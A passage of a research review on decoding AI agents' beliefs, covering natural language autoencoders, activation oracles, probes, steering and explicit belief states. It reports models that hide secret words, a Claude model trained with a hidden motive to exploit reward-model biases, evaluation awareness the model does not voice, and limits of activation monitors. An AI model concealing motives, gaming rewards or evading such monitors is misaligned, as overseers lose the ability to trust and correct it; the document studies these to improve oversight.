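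Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead created conditions in which the belief should become stronger or weaker, and checked whether the NLA's output changed accordingly. For each Opus 4.6 transcript, they generated NLA explanations at 50 random tokens in the model's responses. Another model judged whether each explanation indicated awareness of a test, and they flagged the transcript if any explanation did. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with this judge on 97% of them.

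The researchers first compared tests with real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the NLA flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. It also flagged two of 50 internal transcripts of the coding agent Claude Code, both about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as a rough noise level. The flagged share exceeded 5% in ten of their 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

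They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Both comparisons change the text as well as the belief, so a verbalizer that only described the text would also pass. Some of the flagged explanations for SWE-bench included the benchmark's name. The verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may itself recognize the benchmark's format from information about the prompt in the activation. A model can also recognize a familiar kind of problem without concluding that someone is testing it.

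In a third check, the researchers steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a matched prompt that didn't. Adding this difference to the model's activations increased the number of flagged transcripts in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced the number. The evaluation prompts stayed the same, so this is better evidence that the verbalizer responds to the model's internal state. But it shows only that the verbalizer can detect a signal the researchers added, and the signal in an ordinary run may be much weaker or take a different form.

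These figures don't measure how strongly the model believed something. The researchers read 50 explanations from each transcript, so if the explanations were independent, a rate of six positives per thousand would flag 26% of transcripts. Reading 500 from each would flag many more, even though the model's beliefs hadn't changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the measure isn't calibrated and recommend it only for comparing conditions.

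The NLA can also miss the belief altogether. Across all the blackmail test transcripts, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA's explanations indicated it. Even at tokens right next to such a remark, the explanations showed no sign of the suspicion. However, one explanation did include the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" when the model had written no such suspicion.

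Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, though simpler, would prompt it to combine clues that it might not have combined while acting. A deceptive model could also lie. The researchers speculate that the verbalizer is less able to draw new conclusions because it receives only one activation.

An NLA also lets researchers edit a belief in words. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's explanation of the activation at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They used the reconstructor to convert both versions to vectors, then added the difference to the model's activations at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with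 a random vector. Since the edit didn't tell the model to choose an odd number, the explanation probably contained information about the reward that affected the choice. But the result was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

### Invented details

NLAs often confabulate, producing fluent but false claims. One explanation for a rhyme about a hungry rabbit quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a specific source that the passage didn't include.

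Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims like these against the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but false claims on the right topic contributed more than unrelated false claims. Training may therefore reward a wrong detail if it is close enough to the topic to help the reconstructor.

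True claims were also more likely to recur at neighboring tokens. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm them with other methods. In one case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 to Opus 4.6 when the answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations indicated that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and mentioned deception only at the token where it gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces the features that influence an output, confirmed that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's result. This supports the account of where 491 came from but is little evidence about deception.

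These checks cover only claims about the text. No one knows whether claims about the model's beliefs are false about as often, because there is nothing to compare them with.

### Reading the model or reading the prompt?

Even a correct explanation may reveal nothing about the model's beliefs, because the verbalizer could recover the prompt from the activation and then answer from the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method answered 64% correctly from activations, and the same language model answered 64% correctly from the original text alone. With Ministral 8B, accuracy was 61% from activations and 68% from the text alone.

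The verbalizer may also answer from its own knowledge. To separate this from the knowledge of the model under study, the target, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up favorite foods, sports and countries of origin, and controlled which model learned about them:

| Target learned the facts | Verbalizer learned the facts | Correct answers across methods and questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
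| Yes | Yes | 15% to 47% |
| No | Yes | 12% to 50% |

The last row is the most damaging, since a faithful translation of the target's activations should have scored zero. Each question in the last two rows had at most ten possible answers, so the verbalizer may have been guessing among answers it had learned. Either way, the verbalizer's own knowledge was being reported as the target's. The zero in the first row is less conclusive because there may have been little for a verbalizer to find. In the second condition, a linear probe on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

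Activation oracles face the same objection, and their training strengthens it. They are trained mostly to predict nearby words, so an oracle may paraphrase the text around an activation instead of reading anything deeper. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026). An accompanying blog post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes a test in which nearby words couldn't help the oracle. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B two versions of each of 25 problems, one complete and one missing necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its responses to both versions.

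If the oracle had detected the model's situation, it should have responded differently to the same phrase in the two contexts. Instead, it gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. Some of these failures may have occurred because the activations at those few words didn't encode what was missing. But in a separate set of tests, about half of the oracle's answers were also too vague to be very useful.

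Text inversion can't explain all of the oracles' successes. When Jakkli and colleagues weakly steered a model toward talking like a pirate, its text hardly changed. The oracle detected the change, but a language model that read only the text did not. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that training oracles on questions they can answer from the activations, but not by recovering nearby text, modestly reduced vagueness and hallucination.

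NLAs sometimes quote their input too, though an explanation of a few hundred tokens can't reproduce a much longer context.

### Words that a model has learned to hide

Experiments on models trained to keep a secret provide a stronger reply to the text-inversion objection. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. Each copy had a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They then gave all three copies of a model the same prompts, which asked for the secret but contained none of the three words.

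The verbalizers' outputs in these prompts included the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another copy's secret word at no more than 2.8%. The text was identical, so the difference must have come from the activations. The verbalizers were trained only on the original models, so they couldn't have learned from training which copy had which word.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. This removes much of what the models share, including information about the prompt. The verbalizer's description of the difference contained the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so an investigator could find the secret without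 the model writing anything.

These experiments show that verbalizers can convey information that is in the activations but not in the text. But a secret word is easy to recover because it is an ordinary word that the verbalizer already knows, and training has made it relevant to everything the model does. An agent's belief that one file is locked may be represented much more weakly in the activations.

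Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those biases. An AI investigator without access to the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already contained information about the fictional study, and explanations that mentioned the study could have come from those weights rather than from the activations. An investigator looking for a hidden motive can use information from either source, but an estimate of what the model had in mind at a particular step requires information from the activations.

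### Telling a true account from a close rival

Denamganaï tested whether explanations help a reader choose between specific claims. The test is a speaker-listener game rather than an agent task. The speaker, a verbalizer, describes an activation, and the listener, a monitor, uses the description to pick the true account of a conversation from among false ones. The game is partially observable because the verbalizer doesn't see the accounts, so it can't tailor its description to rule out the false ones.

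The experiment used about 95 real conversations with each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. To make the false accounts, a language model changed one or two claims in the true one. The score corrects for how well a monitor does with evidence from the wrong conversations. If $f$ is its score with shuffled evidence and $s$ its score with the right evidence, the gain is

$$\frac{s-f}{1-f}$$

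Monitors using Qwen's activations or explanations gained 58% to 74% on the easier task of matching an account to its conversation. A language model reading the explanations gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it had to reject closely matched false accounts. The same monitor gained 92% to 100% when it read the transcript, and 19% when it read an activation oracle's answers instead of the explanations.

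The harder task, distinguishing statements that differ by a single claim, matters more for estimating an agent's beliefs about its surroundings. For example, "The agent is checking which log files it may move" identifies the situation but doesn't show whether the agent believes "beta.log is locked" or "beta.log is unlocked".

Investigators can read the transcript to find out what a conversation contains, so Denamganaï also tested a fact that can't be determined from the transcript. The model answered multiple-choice questions without writing any reasoning, sometimes with a hint in the prompt. Denamganaï reran it without the hint to see whether the hint had caused its answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little of this information. The NLA had lost information that a probe could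 find once researchers knew what to look for. Both models are fairly small, and the NLAs for Claude may preserve more.

### Monitoring agents in late 2026

Compute also limits how many activations an NLA can explain. The NLAs for Claude generate about 500 tokens to explain one activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Torrielli and colleagues tried to predict which positions would be worth explaining. On three of their four datasets, explaining only 5% of positions, chosen based on the chat's structure, preserved about 96% of the success rate from explaining them all. They counted an audit as successful if it produced at least one explanation about the threat they were looking for, which is easier than establishing what the model believed about that threat.

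Demand for such tools is growing as models write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

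By May 2026, Anthropic had used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment, but considered them too expensive for large-scale monitoring of models in training. NLAs also make errors, so a monitor that relied on them alone could miss a suspicion the model had just written down, as happened in the blackmail test, or stop an agent because of a fabricated detail in the verbalizer's output.

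## Does the agent act on the belief that is decoded?

An agent may hold a correct belief but not act on it. Okcu and colleagues looked for such failures in GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a 9×9 grid with walls, a goal, a key and a locked door. The door blocks the way to the goal, so the agent has to walk over the key first. Its state is its position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open, which makes 142 possible states in the one layout they used. At each step, the prompt showed the current grid and whether the agent had the key, but none of its earlier moves. The agent reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs.

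As with the earlier grid-world maps, the prompt hid nothing, so the ideal posterior was certain of the state at every step.

### Splitting the regret

To judge whether a move fits a belief, researchers also need to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value the agent places on the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$. If the agent knows the state, its regret is the value of the best action minus the value of the action it took. If it has only a belief $b$, its expected regret is

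$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s,a')\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

The first term is the score of someone who learns the true state before choosing. An agent with only a belief can't do that. The best it can do is pick the single action with the highest average value, which scores $\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[Q(s,a')]$. Subtracting and adding this score splits the regret in two:

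$$\Delta=\underbrace{\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{b}[Q(s,a')]-\mathbb{E}_{b}[Q(s,a)]}_{R}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{b}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s,a')\Big]-\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{b}[Q(s,a')]}_{I}$$

$R$ is the belief-action gap, the value lost by not taking the best action under the belief. $I$ is the expected value of perfect information, the value the agent could gain by learning the state before acting. Neither can be negative, and $I$ doesn't depend on what the agent did.

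Suppose an agent believes the key is on its left with probability 0.6 and on its right with probability 0.4. Moving toward the key is worth 1, and moving away from it is worth 0. The agent moves right, which scores 0.4 on average. Someone who knew where the key was would always score 1, so the regret is 0.6. Moving left would have scored 0.6, so $R$ is 0.2, and the other 0.4 is $I$. If the agent had moved left, $R$ would have been zero and the regret would have been 0.4, all of it $I$.

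*STOCKTAKE* (2026) makes a similar separation in tasks where agents have to infer a shift in demand or a failing supplier from noisy signs. The benchmark compares agents with a Bayesian program given only the information they get, because a comparison with an all-knowing player wouldn't separate what an agent didn't know from what it knew but didn't act on.

### Measuring the gap

To decode beliefs, Okcu and colleagues trained separate probes for position, key and door. They applied the probes to the last three tokens of the prompt and the last three tokens of the reasoning. They then multiplied the three probes' outputs and removed impossible combinations to get a probability for each state. To find out which action the model would choose before reasoning, they forced it to move immediately.

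They estimated the values by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from an agent's choices to preferences that would explain them. Their version assumes that the agent usually picks the action with the highest value, but sometimes errs at random:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

The value of a state is a weighted sum of the model's average activations in that state. Training sets the weights to make the agent's moves as probable as possible. One value model covers moves made without reasoning, and another covers moves made after reasoning.

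| Decisions | Reasoning | Gap R | Value of information I | Regret Δ = R + I | Entropy of the decoded belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,194 | before | 0.467 | 0.214 | 0.681 | 1.494 |
| All 3,194 | after | 0.268 | 0.314 | 0.582 | 2.085 |
| 2,465 with all probes correct | before | 0.514 | 0.163 | 0.676 | 1.106 |
| 2,465 with all probes correct | after | 0.288 | 0.266 | 0.554 | 1.811 |
| 762 in states new to the probes | before | 0.316 | 0.384 | 0.700 | 2.788 |
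| 762 in states new to the probes | after | 0.199 | 0.472 | 0.670 | 3.020 |

After reasoning, the belief-action gap was about 43% smaller, although the decoded belief was less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent's actions more consistent with its belief about the state without making that belief more precise.

### What a worse probe does to R

$R$ can also fall because the probe gets worse, even if the agent's belief and action stay the same. In the two-state example, suppose the agent moves right while the probe assigns probability 0.95 to the key being on the left. $R$ is then 0.90 and $I$ is 0.05. If the probe's probability drops to 0.60, the same move gives an $R$ of 0.20 and an $I$ of 0.40. In the table, $R$ also falls while $I$ and the entropy rise.

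The probes did get worse after reasoning. In states they hadn't seen in training, their best guess at the agent's exact position was right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The differences between the groups of decisions in the table also suggest that $R$ depends on the probe. Before reasoning, $R$ was 0.316 in the new states and 0.467 overall. These states were new only to the probes, so the agent had no obvious reason to behave more consistently in them, but the decoded beliefs there were much vaguer. Looking only at decisions where every probe was correct doesn't remove the problem, because the entropy rose in those too.

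Some of the uncertainty came from the probes. In 15 states, Okcu and colleagues asked the model whether each neighboring cell was blocked, and it was right every time. Probes on the activations from the original decisions were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The question gave the model another chance to read the grid, so its correct answers don't prove that it used this information when it moved.

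A simple check would be to replace the decoded belief with the true state, which the prompt displays. $I$ would then be zero, and $R$ would be the ordinary regret. If $R$ still fell after reasoning, the probe couldn't have produced the improvement.

Some evidence comes from studying tool use without probes. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgments about whether a task needed a tool with whether they called one. A large Qwen3 model without reasoning often judged correctly but failed to act on that judgment. This was more common than the reverse, a wrong judgment with the right action, by 42.58 percentage points. In the reasoning version, the difference was only 1.96 points. There could still be many mismatches when the difference is near zero, because mismatches in opposite directions cancel out.

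### What wrong values do to R

The value models predicted the agent's moves poorly. In states held out from their training, they predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. The moves made without reasoning were unevenly distributed, so always guessing the most common one might have beaten 29.2%. A large $R$ before reasoning may therefore mean that the fitted values don't describe the agent, rather than that it ignored its belief. The better fit after reasoning would tend to lower $R$ by itself.

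The activations don't seem to have limited the fit. In a separate grid with four rooms, the same kind of model reached 45.4% accuracy when trained on the agent's moves and 96.0% when trained on a planner's optimal moves. In the key-and-door grid, the action the agent favored was optimal at 76.7% of the points Okcu and colleagues checked during its reasoning. Assuming that the agent wants to reach the goal quickly might predict its moves better than the fitted values do.

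The two value models also have their own scales, so 0.467 and 0.268 aren't strictly in the same units. Dividing $R$ by the regret removes the units, and this share still fell from 69% before reasoning to 46% after it, so a change of scale can't explain the whole fall.

A different error occurs when the agent repeats a mistake, because the mistake can look like a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't separate what an agent wants from how badly it plans. Any preferences can explain any behavior if the agent is assumed to plan in a suitable way, and favoring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions, such as that errors are random. But if the agent walks into the same wall every time it reaches a certain cell, researchers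 who assume random errors will infer that it wants to stay there. $R$ will then be close to zero even though the move was a mistake.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test whether any preferences could make an agent's actions fit its stated probabilities, without estimating values. One requirement is that a belief should contain all the information about the true state that affects the action, a condition Wilder defends. Another is that as a state becomes more probable, choices should shift toward actions that are better in that state.

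On four medical diagnosis tasks, the choices of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout contained information about the patient that was missing from their stated probabilities. Taking the model's choice into account reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and R1, and by 15% for Llama. In the key-and-door grid, the same test could show whether the agent's moves depend on its true position in ways that the decoded belief does not capture.

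The gap between belief and action may be smaller in stronger models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each case, such as how likely a patient was to have kidney disease and whether to test for it. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. These predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, but were much less accurate for weak models. The models made single decisions about a yes-or-no fact, which is easier than finding a route through a grid.

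### How the decision forms

Okcu and colleagues tracked 1,276 decisions as they formed, using forced answering at up to 80 points in the reasoning. The average probability of the action the agent eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was almost the same when they counted only the text before the agent first mentioned a possible move, so the agent wasn't just repeating a move it had written down.

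The preferred action changed six times on average, and the last change typically came about halfway through the reasoning. Even when the model gave its eventual action a probability above 0.9, its preference still had a 9% chance of changing later.

If the agent changed its preferred action because it had corrected a belief, its answers about the grid should change at the same time. For 46 decisions, the researchers asked after each sentence whether each of the four neighboring cells was a wall, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred action changed 682 times. At least one of the six answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of these cases (2.1%). All six answers stayed correct in 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one.

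The six questions covered only the agent's immediate surroundings. An agent that realizes a corridor is a dead end may change direction without changing its mind about any neighboring cell. Counting right and wrong answers also misses changes in confidence. The answers did help to predict whether an optimal preference would turn into a worse one within three sentences. Adding them to the predictor's inputs raised its average precision from 0.273 to 0.334, compared with 0.066 for random ranking.

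### Changing the text

Reasoning text had a strong effect on the action. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had made a different move. On average, the model gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. The prompt still had some influence. With most of the reasoning in place, the model preferred the move that matched the reasoning 98.5% of the time when the prompt came from the same decision, but 69% of the time when the prompt came from another.

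The researchers could change the agent's move by adding a single sentence, which said that, after another look at the grid, the correct move was the agent's second choice. When the agent had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested move. At 0.95 or above, it switched 62.5% of the time. A similar sentence that named no move changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases.

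These experiments show that the agent acts on what it has written, but they don't show that it acts on its belief about the grid. The added sentence named a move and gave no new fact. The transplanted reasoning described the agent's situation and stated a plan, and either could have caused the change. In the file-lock task, Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the stated lock values in finished reasoning, and the agent's decision to move the file almost never changed. A test of belief would add a false fact without a plan, such as "the cell above is a wall", early enough for the agent to reason about it.

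### Changing the activations

Information is decodable if a probe can read it, and causally used if the model's behavior depends on it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, proposes a demanding test of use. Let $p(z)=w\cdot z+c$ be a linear probe's reading of the activations $z$. To make the probe read a different value $v$, researchers can change the activations to

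$$\tilde z=z+\frac{v-p(z)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

They then compare what the model does after this edit with what it does when the input really has changed. In the key-and-door grid, the edit could make the probe read "has the key" when the agent doesn't have it. An agent that acted on the decoded belief would head for the door.

Okcu and colleagues changed the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, rather than editing the decoded position, key or door. A nonlinear probe could predict from these activations how decided the agent was. The probe's predictions correlated with the measured decisiveness at 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning.

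Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Copying a small part of the activations from another decision never produced that decision's move. Copying all the activations at the 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the most effective layer. The agent's preference was therefore hard to change at these tokens, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agent used the beliefs decoded earlier.

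### Why failed steering doesn't prove the information unused

After an edit to 12 tokens at one layer, the model may still get the original information from the rest of the prompt and reasoning, which later layers can read. Arghal and colleagues tested the same model in similar grids and found that copying a single layer's activations from one grid to another never changed its move, while copying every layer's activations always did. When both grids called for the same move, copying left the move unchanged in all 144 tests, so it wasn't simply disrupting the model. The activations as a whole carried the information that determined the move, even though editing a single layer failed to change it.

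The probe's direction may also be the wrong one to edit, because the weights that read a fact from the activations may differ from how the activations change when the fact changes. Suppose one activation equals $f+10n$, where $f$ is the fact and $n$ is unrelated noise, and another equals $n$. A probe can recover $f$ perfectly by subtracting ten times the second activation from the first, so its direction is (1, −10). But when the fact changes, only the first activation moves, along (1, 0). An edit that copies only the part of this change along the probe's direction moves the first activation by about 1% of the full amount, so it will do almost nothing if the model relies on that activation.

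Something similar probably happened in the file-lock task, where copying along the direction of a nearly perfect probe hardly changed the model's answer. Mouseli and Moayedi report that this direction was almost at right angles to the average difference between locked and unlocked versions, which did control the answer.

Researchers also need to show that their steering method works in at least one case. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), Walsh and Barkett gave Gemma 3 4B stories about gains and losses that were either final or still only on paper. A direction in the activations distinguished the two kinds of story, but steering along it left the median bet unchanged at every strength. They then steered the model along a closely related direction while asking it which kind of story it was reading. The share of "final" answers rose only from 14.0% to 19.8%. If steering barely changes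 the model's judgment of the fact, its failure to change the bet is weak evidence that the bet doesn't depend on that fact. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direction known to steer GPT-OSS-20B, so they couldn't make this check.

A probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many simpler features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Removing features that appeared in both rankings changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features important only to the probe changed about 6%,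 and removing random features changed 1%.

The features in both rankings were chosen partly for their influence on the answer, so their larger effect is unsurprising. The small overlap between the rankings is more informative, because it means a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model relies on. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the features changed 90 answers. Of these, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve, so the edit pushed the model toward answering "False" without making it honest.

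Key possession would be a good belief to test in the key-and-door agent, because the probe identified it correctly in every held-out case before the agent reasoned. Researchers could edit its representation at all layers and at every token that carries it, then ask the agent whether it has the key. If the answer changed but the agent still walked toward the key, that would be much better evidence that the agent fails to act on a belief than finding that a steering direction changes nothing.

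## Does it help to make the agent keep an explicit belief?

Developers can make an agent keep a belief that anyone can read, instead of decoding the agent's belief. Some have the agent write its own belief and act on it, while others have a separate program compute the belief and give it to the agent.

### Acting on a written belief

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, replaced the agent's history with a belief written in ordinary language. The model runs twice per step. It first combines its old belief $b_t$ with its last action and the new observation, then chooses an action from the new belief and the fixed instructions:

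$$b_{t+1}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid b_t,a_t,o_{t+1}),\qquad a_{t+1}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid b_{t+1})$$

In one game of Wordle, where players guess a five-letter word, the agent's belief excluded four letters and included an R. The agent guessed STARE and learned that A and R were in the right places and the other three letters were not in the word. It then based its next guess only on the text of its new belief, which listed seven excluded letters and placed A third and R fourth in the word.

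The researchers tested three models on six tasks, including Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, a murder mystery and customer service. On most tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well without its full history as with it. In the murder mystery it did much better without the full history, because with it the model tended to keep gathering clues until it ran out of turns. The performance of DeepSeek R1 and V3 generally fell more without the history.

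A mistake in one written belief carries over to the next. In a Mastermind game with the secret code 4518, R1 guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were correct. Three of the codes in its previous belief fitted this result, but R1 falsely recalled feedback on a guess it had never made and kept only 4527 and 4537 in its new belief. Without the history, the agent can't check for such a mistake and has to wait for an observation that contradicts the belief. By then it may have too few turns left. Agents also repeated useless questions, because if a customer answered "I'm not sure" and the agent left its belief unchanged, it had no record of having asked.

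In PABU, Jiang and colleagues give the agent a different kind of record, which contains the task, the current stage of progress, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions now available, and any observations the model chose to save. They state that the record isn't a probability distribution over hidden states, so it is a belief state only in a loose sense. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 81.0% of tasks in AgentGym, a collection of eight environments, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model trained on the same runs.

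Most of that improvement may come from the training data. On household tasks, Jiang and colleagues changed the data and the prompt separately:

| Actions the model learned to imitate | What the prompt contained | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All actions from successful runs | Full history | 48.5% |
| Only actions that advanced the task | Full history | 80.5% |
| As above, with unhelpful actions replaced by helpful ones | Full history | 84.5% |
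| As above, with unhelpful actions replaced by helpful ones | PABU's record | 90.0% |

Better training actions account for 36 of the 41.5 points gained, and PABU's record accounts for the other 5.5. The record also halved the amount of text the model had to read.

*Agent-BRACE*, which introduces a rival method, also found that PABU transferred poorly when agents were trained on one kind of text adventure and tested on others. With Qwen3-4B, PABU solved 82.2% of the kind of games it had trained on but only 32.5% of cooking games. An agent that learned to output actions directly through reinforcement learning solved 75.5% of the cooking games.

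In Agent-BRACE, one model writes separate claims about the environment and labels how certain each one is, on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". Another model chooses the action based on these claims and the latest observation. Recording uncertainty matters in problems like Tiger, where the best guess alone isn't enough to decide whether to open a door. Agent-BRACE solved 79.3% of games across the three kinds, compared with 74.0% for the agent that output actions directly, although it solved fewer of the cooking games.

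The labels became more accurate as episodes went on. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, fell from 0.40 to 0.28. However, if this is the usual version for yes-or-no claims, giving every claim a probability of 50% would score 0.25, slightly better than the labels' final score.

### Why agents fail to revise their beliefs

An agent left to infer the state from its history can also ignore what it has just seen, like the household agent that went looking for a knife already in front of it. Wang and colleagues collected 100 such cases and asked the model a yes-or-no question about the neglected fact. They measured how far it favored "yes" over "no", then subtracted the same difference for the question asked without any history:

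$$\beta(h,q)=\big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h,q)-\ell_{\text{no}}(h,q)\big]-\big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\varnothing,q)-\ell_{\text{no}}(\varnothing,q)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for each answer, $h$ is the history and $q$ is the question. The subtraction removes any general preference for one answer.

Before the agent acted, its responses favored neither the right answer nor the wrong one. After it acted, but before it saw the result, they strongly favored the wrong one. Seeing the result then moved them only slightly toward the right one. Wang and colleagues use the term "belief inertia" for this tendency to keep believing that an action had its expected effect. They chose cases in which the agent had already ignored an observation, so the experiment is evidence of how such failures develop but not of how common they are.

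Adding a description of the true state to the prompt made the answers correct and helped the agents complete more of the tasks, so wrong beliefs contributed to these failures. But in the file-lock task, many violations remained even with an accurate table of the locks.

As a remedy, they have the agent write what it expected to happen, compare this with the observation, and then update a written belief that replaces the history. Success rates rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points when they only prompted the model to do this and by 10.4 when they trained it. They argue that this helps because the written expectation makes any mismatch with the observation explicit. But in their formula for this step, the model already has the new observation when it writes its "expectation", so it could copy the observation. A stricter version would ask for the prediction before showing the model the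 result.

### Why reward alone may not fix this

Zou and colleagues explain why ordinary reinforcement learning may leave belief tracking weak. If an agent questioning a patient ignores the answer to a good question, that question earns no more reward than a useless one, so the agent doesn't learn to ask it. An agent that asks few good questions then gets little practice at using answers. Zou and colleagues call this cycle information self-locking.

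To test the first half of the explanation, they kept the agent's questions fixed and used either a hand-written rule or a stronger model to update the belief. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more strongly with reward, so the answers had contained useful information that the agent's own updates failed to use. In MediQ, the medical task, training also raised a measure of how consistently the agent kept to its initial judgment, from 78.7 to 92.8.

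Their training method, AREW, gives credit to individual steps. It marks a question as helpful if it brings out new information. It marks an update as helpful if the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer rises. The method then adjusts the credit $A_t$ that reinforcement learning would normally give step $t$:

$$\hat A_t=A_t+\lambda u_t$$

where $u_t$ is positive for helpful steps and negative for unhelpful ones, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. On MediQ, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 50.5 with ordinary training to 57.3 with credit for questions and 61.3 with credit for updates as well. On one task that required estimating a user's preferences, the same three scores were 18.3, 32.0 and 80.3.

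The last result may not be reliable. When the researchers reversed 10% of the marks on that task, the score fell to 40.0, but reversing 20% gave 65.0. More errors shouldn't help, so the scores probably vary a lot between training runs. Zou and colleagues use the agent's stated confidence only as a training signal and don't assume that it is the agent's belief.

Lidayan and colleagues graded the agent's written beliefs directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to find a three-character code, a task in which a program can list exactly which codes remain possible. A belief earned a reward only if it matched that list. The trained agent started well behind one that kept its full history, but eventually did about 20% better.

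For a programming task with no such list, they rewarded the agent when its belief made the latest observation easier to predict. A belief that merely copied the observation would score well. The reward sped up learning at first, but after 100 training steps the agent did no better than one trained without it.

### Letting a program compute the belief

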